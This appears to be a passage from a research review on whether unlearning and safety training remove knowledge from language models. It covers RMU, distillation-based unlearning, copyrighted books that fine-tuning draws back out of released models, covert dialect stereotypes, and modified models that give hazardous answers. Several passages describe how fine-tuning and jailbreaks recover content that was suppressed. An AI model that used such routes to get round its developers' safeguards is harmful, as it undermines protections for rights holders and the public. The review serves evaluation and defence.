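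The figures are rough, however. All the methods start from the same model, so $I(Y;B)$ should be the same for each, but the published parts for Llama add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU.

RMU's low score should also be interpreted cautiously, because RMU scrambles the activations that the audit reads. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on RMU models even though jailbreaks still work on them, and in every test described here, fine-tuning restored much of what RMU had hidden. A low score therefore does not prove that the content is gone from the weights. A high score is more informative, since the audit tends to underestimate how much remains. The audit also measures whether the model can distinguish forgotten texts from others, not whether it knows what they say, and all the facts it used were learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

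*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows, in a network much simpler than a language model, that suppression can weaken a representation as well as hide it, depending on which weights the training changes. The network compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them, and it was trained to stop reporting one feature. When only the output stage could change, resetting a single number in that stage raised detection of the feature from chance (0.5) to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. When the earlier stage could change equally fast, the same reset did nothing, and a linear probe found almost no trace of the feature, though more flexible probes still found some.

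### Entangled knowledge

Unlearning often damages knowledge that developers want to keep. The usual explanation is entanglement, meaning the model uses the same activations or weights for wanted and unwanted subjects. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this explanation in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026) by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

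One study pretrained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking to separate biology from other subjects. Masking was on for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training, depending on the model. Shilov and colleagues, who devised the method to remove knowledge, deleted the reserved weights after training, but this study kept them. More masking moved the activations for biology articles further from those for other articles, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent.

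Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology in each model with three methods and compared how much the loss on other subjects rose for the same increase in biology loss. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the loss on other subjects rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. With the third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values, the ratio was only 1.3 and the error ranges overlapped.

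Neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry are a harder case, because nothing in the unlearning methods explicitly protected them. Gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the entangled model. RMU did too little damage to rank the models clearly.

The experiment is good evidence that something about the separated models makes unlearning cleaner. The separation of activations may be only part of the cause, because masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few reserved weights. Knowledge stored in one place may be easier to target whether or not its activations overlap with those of other knowledge.

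Wybitul and colleagues did not test relearning, so the experiment does not show whether biology would take longer to relearn in the separated models. Less collateral damage would let a developer unlearn more aggressively, which might remove more of the knowledge. But a model with biology in a few reserved weights might satisfy the unlearning loss by switching those weights off, and a little fine-tuning could then switch them on again. Fine-tuning all six unlearned models on biology, alongside a model pretrained without it, would settle the question for models of this size.

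Entanglement may also affect which facts leak. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how closely the people and things they mention are connected in source texts. Before unlearning, models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights recalled the answers to well-connected questions more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). Unlearning by training on generic replacement text weakened the correlation but left it positive. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set made it slightly negative (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that gradient ascent disrupts the stored knowledge itself, whereas training on replacement text only suppresses the output.

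Their strongest evidence comes from rewriting questions to mention more, or better-connected, names. After gradient ascent, the rewriting lowered the share of poorly connected questions answered correctly from 13 to 4 percent. But before the rewriting, 37 percent of the well-connected questions in this experiment were answered correctly, compared with 13 percent of the poorly connected ones, which is the opposite of what a negative correlation would predict. The reversal therefore needs confirmation.

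### Distillation into a fresh model

All of these methods adjust a model that already holds the knowledge, but distillation can train a new one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a randomly initialised student can copy an unlearned teacher's behaviour without acquiring the knowledge that the teacher suppresses.

They first tested what happens when a model that has already learned an unwanted skill is trained to imitate one that never learned it. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. They trained a third model in the same way, starting from random weights. In a parallel experiment, the unwanted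 skill was multiplication and division, and the skill to keep was addition and subtraction.

Each imitator's outputs met the standard of retrain equivalence, the usual target of unlearning. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the never-exposed model. The arithmetic experiment gave the same pattern. Two models with nearly identical predictions can therefore differ greatly in what their weights retain. This is the clearest evidence so far that no test of ordinary outputs can show that knowledge has been erased.

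The training signal explains the difference. If $p(y)$ is the teacher's probability for the next token $y$ and $q(y)$ is the student's, the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ with respect to the student's score for $y$ is

$$q(y) - p(y).$$

The teacher affects the student only through $p$, so any knowledge that doesn't affect the teacher's predictions isn't passed on. The student's random starting weights also contain no knowledge of Korean. In the bilingual model, the same gradient vanishes as soon as the predictions match, so training doesn't remove the knowledge that remains in the weights.

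In practice, a developer has no model that was never exposed to the undesirable content and could serve as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore used models that had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that trains the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on the forget set. They distilled each teacher into a new student model on unlabelled pretraining data. This data could include Korean text, but the student learned to match the teacher's uninformative predictions instead of the real next words.

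Every distilled model resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some came close to a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on how well the teacher suppresses the skill. After RMU, the teacher still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems and only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems. The equal-probability teacher solved 1.3 and 80 percent, respectively. The RMU teacher's student also resisted relearning less, perhaps because the teacher's predictions passed on some of the skill.

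The drawback is the cost of training a new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing, and then repair it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\mathrm{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). More damage gives more resistance but needs more repair. At the strongest setting, this method, UNDO, resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to label all of it.

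Lee and colleagues matched full retraining on the language and arithmetic tasks. They also report more durable unlearning on WMDP, but no one has shown a match with full retraining for that kind of knowledge. Korean makes up half of the bilingual model's data and is easy to tell from English, while dangerous facts are rare and surrounded by legitimate science. If the teacher model lost some of that science during unlearning, a student distilled from it would lack it too.

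The saving is also modest for a large model. The base stages of Olmo 3's 32B model took about 47 days, so at the same ratio UNDO would take 28 to 38 days. The method is more attractive to developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, because they would only have to unlearn the unwanted subject in the teacher first.

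## What released models still reproduce

Most experiments on planted documents, filtering and unlearning used fairly small models, often with the researchers' own post-training. Commercial models are much larger and have gone through their developers' full safety training, so their outputs show how well that training works in practice. But developers rarely publish their training data, and there is no version of a model such as GPT-4o trained without the undesirable content to compare it with. If the model writes something prejudiced or dangerous, an outsider usually can't tell whether it retained this from pretraining, learned it in post-training or inferred it from other information it had learned.

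Long verbatim passages are the one kind of content for which researchers can show survival without a clean model for comparison. A model could not guess 400 consecutive words of a particular novel, so if it writes them without having them in its prompt, it must have learned them in training.

### Whole books in base models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. The researchers took overlapping passages of 100 tokens from the whole length of each book and computed the probability that a model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50:

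$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Because $p$ is a product of 50 probabilities, it would be only about 0.5 percent even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1 percent, which requires a geometric mean of about 87 percent per token. Models rarely reach that level on text they haven't memorised, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

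By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it wrote out a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book. Memorisation differs so much between models and between books that an average over many books is a poor estimate for any one of them.

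All 14 models continue text instead of answering as chatbots, so the study shows what pretraining can leave behind but not what happens to it during later training.

### The same text after instruction tuning

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, measured how much of a book a model still reproduces after later training. They gave the model a summary of each passage and asked it 100 times to write the passage out in full. They then looked for runs of at least five consecutive words that appeared both in an answer and anywhere in the book, leaving out words that the summary had supplied in the same sequence. Coverage is the share of the book's words that fall within at least one of these runs.

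For Llama 3.1 405B, coverage reached 92 percent in the base model, with matches of up to 2,680 words. In the instruction-tuned version, it was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent. After further fine-tuning, it rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Someone who tested only the instruction-tuned version might have concluded that post-training had removed most of the text.

Post-training may have suppressed the memorised text simply by teaching the model to do what people ask, so the drop after instruction tuning may have little to do with copyright or safety. A chat model asked to turn a summary into a passage will normally write new prose that fits the summary, because the request seems to call for that. The released version of GPT-4o did this, following the plot of the books closely but using different words.

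The main experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 81 books by 47 authors. In the most informative ones, the researchers fine-tuned each model only on books by Haruki Murakami and tested it on 51 books by 32 other authors. The table gives the longest match in any single answer for two of these books, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*.

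| Model | *Handmaid's Tale*, coverage | Longest match | *Sapiens*, coverage | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as released | 6.3% | 18 words | 8.5% | 20 words |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 72.3% | 425 words | 68.1% | 327 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 70.8% | 326 words | 85.1% | 445 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned | 50.6% | 244 words | 74.4% | 393 words |

The baseline comes from GPT-4o alone, so the table does not show how much fine-tuning changed the other two models.

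GPT-4o cannot have learned 425 words of *The Handmaid's Tale* from being fine-tuned on Murakami's novels, because the novels do not contain them. Chance cannot explain the match either, since a model with a 90 percent chance of getting each word right would write 425 in a row less than once in $10^{19}$ attempts. The text must have been in GPT-4o's weights before the fine-tuning and survived whatever safety training OpenAI had given it. Deeb and Roger used the same reasoning when they fine-tuned a model on some unlearned facts and recovered others.

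Fine-tuning on other authors' novels, including Virginia Woolf's, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had a much weaker effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data have to overlap with what the model saw in pretraining, and that such data reactivate memorised text in general. Real novels may instead restore a literary style, which then leads the model to produce the memorised sentences. Similarly, the names of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark returned once fine-tuning had restored the sentence template around them.

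When prompted with a summary of one passage, the models often recited a different passage from the same book. This was true of 40 percent of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 21 percent of Gemini's and 14 percent of DeepSeek's. These passages tended to resemble the prompt in meaning. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models store text by association, so that a theme or an author's name can bring up related passages.

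What a product shows users can also differ from what its model would write. Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it would have quoted, such as *Sapiens*. This kind of filter checks the output against known texts and doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers have also extracted copyrighted text from production systems without fine-tuning them.

### Where the passages came from

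None of the three developers discloses its full pretraining corpus, so Liu and colleagues instead searched two public web corpora for the 50 longest matches from each book. Each corpus has about 4 trillion tokens, and the Allen Institute for AI had used both for its Olmo models. About 90 percent of the matches longer than 150 words were in neither corpus, but 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models had trained on complete copies.

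The 90 percent figure depends on matching capital letters and punctuation exactly. When the researchers ignored these, only about 13 percent of the longest matches were missing. Most of the long passages are therefore on the open web, and a model could have learned them from quotations, study guides or stray copies. Books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads also had higher coverage (rank correlation 0.70). This is consistent with repeated exposure online, but popular books may also have appeared more often in whatever collections the developers used.

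This uncertainty matters for removal. If a model learned a novel from one file, a developer can leave out that file and pretrain again, but if it learned the novel from thousands of quotations, the developer faces the same problem as the person in Jha and colleagues' example who wants a model to forget a song.

### The dispute over coverage

Cooper (2026), first author of the 200-book study, published a reply in September titled *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text, but rejects the coverage figures and therefore the claim that the models reproduced up to 85 or 90 percent of a book.

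Cooper's first objection is that five words are too few. Researchers in this field normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call text memorised. As a rough illustration, suppose a good model has a 30 percent chance of choosing each next word the author chose. It then has a 0.24 percent chance ($0.3^5$) of matching a given run of five words in one answer, and about a 22 percent chance of matching it at least once in 100 answers. For a run of 37 words, the chance in one answer is about $10^{-19}$. Pooling many answers therefore adds many accidental short matches but hardly any long ones.

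The summaries are another problem, because they may give away the wording. GPT-4o wrote them at about half the length of each passage and kept the original order of events. Cooper gives an invented example of a summary that mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to a marsh. A model that has never seen the book could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and if the book has the same sentence, those eight words count as memorised. Excluding five-word runs that also appear in the summary does not help here, because the summary has the same names and places arranged differently.

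Liu and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models on books that cannot have been in their training data, such as novels published after training ended. Such a test would reveal both problems, and the models' coverage of those books would be the false-positive rate.

They did run several others, which answer part of the objection. When they compared the fine-tuned models' answers for one book with the text of an unrelated book, average coverage was 11 percent, well below the averages in the main experiments (35 percent for books by the author used in fine-tuning and 49 percent for books by others). Common phrases alone therefore cannot explain the results. But the models had not received summaries of the unrelated book, so the comparison cannot measure how much the summaries revealed.

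A further check found almost no correlation (within ±0.09) between a summary's overlap with its passage and the length of the longest match. This is good evidence that the summaries did not cause the long matches, which Cooper does not dispute. The recitations from the wrong part of a book support the same conclusion, since a summary of one chapter can hardly supply the wording of another. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence about the short matches that make up much of the coverage.

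The experiment with machine-written stories comes closest to the missing test, because those models received the same kind of summary. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3 percent to 19.4 percent after this fine-tuning, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues describe the result as near-zero extraction. Cooper points out that it is inconsistent to treat 19.4 percent as nearly nothing in a control when the main results would count it as a fifth of a book. The true false-positive rate might also be higher, since training on real novels could make a model better at guessing a novelist's phrasing.

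The results for individual books show that coverage can be misleading. After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o reached 47 percent coverage on John Grisham's thriller *The Client*, almost as high as DeepSeek's 51 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*. But GPT-4o's longest match with the passage it had to write was 20 words, compared with DeepSeek's 244. GPT-4o may have memorised *The Client* in small fragments, or it may just be good at writing like a thriller, and the coverage figure fits both explanations. Cooper counts 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20 and 51 percent but no match longer than 20 words.

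Liu and colleagues also argue that the three models memorised the same parts of the same books, because coverage per book correlated at 0.90 or more between models. Shared training data could explain this, as they suggest, but false positives would also produce some agreement, because all three models received the same summaries and would tend to produce the same predictable sentences. Repeating the comparison with only the long matches would show how much of the agreement comes from memorised text.

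The evidence shows that long passages from at least some books survived safety training in all three models, but how much of each book survived is unknown. Even with a false-positive rate of 30 percentage points, Gemini would still have retained a large part of *Sapiens*, since its answers included 1,379 separate matches of more than 20 words. The same rate could account for most of the result for *The Client*.

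### From memorised text to market harm

Cooper also disputes the legal conclusions. Liu and colleagues argue that users could extract large parts of a book "with little effort" and read them instead of buying it. But users can't necessarily do this just because a model has memorised some of the text. The words it reproduces from a book are scattered across tens of thousands of answers and mixed with invented text. Someone would need the book itself to write the summaries, pick out the genuine fragments and put them in order.

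Measuring coverage is also expensive. Cooper estimates that generating GPT-4o's answers for the 81 books, at 100 answers per passage, cost about $11,500, not counting the other two models. Liu and colleagues do not report what they spent. A person who wanted one particular passage would need far fewer answers.

Text stored in a model's weights may matter in law even if extracting it is impractical. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which the English High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not infringe copyright in the United Kingdom, because the model did not store its training data. Cooper and colleagues note in the study of 200 books that a United States court that considered a model to be an infringing copy could in principle order its destruction. Suppressing the outputs would not answer a claim that the model itself is an infringing copy. The 200-book study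 does not clearly favour either side in these lawsuits, because its results complicate both the developers' defence and any case brought on behalf of all authors.

### Stereotypes that dialect brings out

Researchers can test a model for stereotypes by keeping the meaning of a prompt the same and varying only a cue to who is speaking. Sociolinguists have long done this with human listeners, who judge recordings in two dialects without knowing that the same person is speaking in both.

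Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. One text might contain "I be so happy" where the other has "I am so happy". They asked the model what a person who says this is like and compared the probabilities of adjectives that psychologists have used since 1933 to study ethnic stereotypes. For an adjective $a$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the score is

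$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(a \mid \text{dialect text } i)}{P(a \mid \text{standard text } i)},$$

which is positive if the dialect makes the adjective more likely. None of these prompts mentioned race, so the researchers called the resulting stereotypes covert. To measure overt stereotypes, they used prompts that named Black people directly.

The newer models in the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, associated Black people with mostly favourable adjectives when the prompt named them, but chose adjectives such as "lazy" and "aggressive" when given the dialect texts. Dialect also affected decisions. In made-up murder trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose the death penalty in about 28 percent of cases when the statement was in dialect and 23 percent when it was in standard English.

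The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is the most relevant to post-training because OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback. GPT-3.5's overt stereotypes about Black people were much more favourable than GPT-3's, but its covert ones were not clearly different. A developer who checked only what the model wrote when Black people were explicitly mentioned would have thought that the training had worked.

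The two models differed in pretraining as well as human feedback, with GPT-3.5 trained on more computer code. The result is therefore consistent with feedback training having improved the overt associations and left the covert ones unchanged, but it can't prove that feedback caused the difference. The models are also several years old, and current assistants may behave differently.

The training may never have targeted these covert stereotypes. People who rate a chatbot's answers will notice an insult to a named group, but they are much less likely to see the same request in two dialects and compare how the model judges the speakers. If the feedback data contained few such cases, the stereotypes may have survived for the same reason as the commands that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents. OpenAI has not published the feedback data for GPT-3.5, so outsiders cannot check this.

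On this reading, the study shows that suppressing stereotypes for one cue did not suppress them for another. This matters because users reveal who they are in many ways that developers won't think to list. The study does not show that covert stereotypes would resist training aimed at them. To test this, a developer could train a model to give the same judgement for both texts in each pair, then test it on features of the dialect that the training left out. If the model still judged speakers less favourably when they used those features, it would have learned to ignore particular expressions while keeping the association behind them.

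The evidence for where the stereotypes come from is stronger than the evidence that they resist training. Hofmann and colleagues found similar covert stereotypes in GPT-2 and two other early models that were never trained on human feedback, so the association can arise from ordinary text alone. This agrees with the cross-tuning experiments, in which biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. But a dialect also suggests something about class, schooling and how formal a conversation is. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models respond negatively to any dialect or any departure from standard English, and report that neither explains the effect.

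### Hazardous answers

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, reported a test in which all the modified copies of released models failed. If the modifications only removed refusals, the ability to give hazardous answers must have survived the developers' safety training. But modifications can also teach a model something new, as the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment may do, and a pass-or-fail result cannot distinguish between these explanations.

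Even in the first case, the test shows only that the ability was still there, not how the model stores it. A hazardous answer may be a memorised passage, a set of facts that the model combines to answer the question, or an inference from ordinary chemistry and engineering. Filtering the corpus would do more to prevent the first two than the third. Unlike a reproduced page of *The Handmaid's Tale*, a correct answer to a dangerous question does not show which document it came from.
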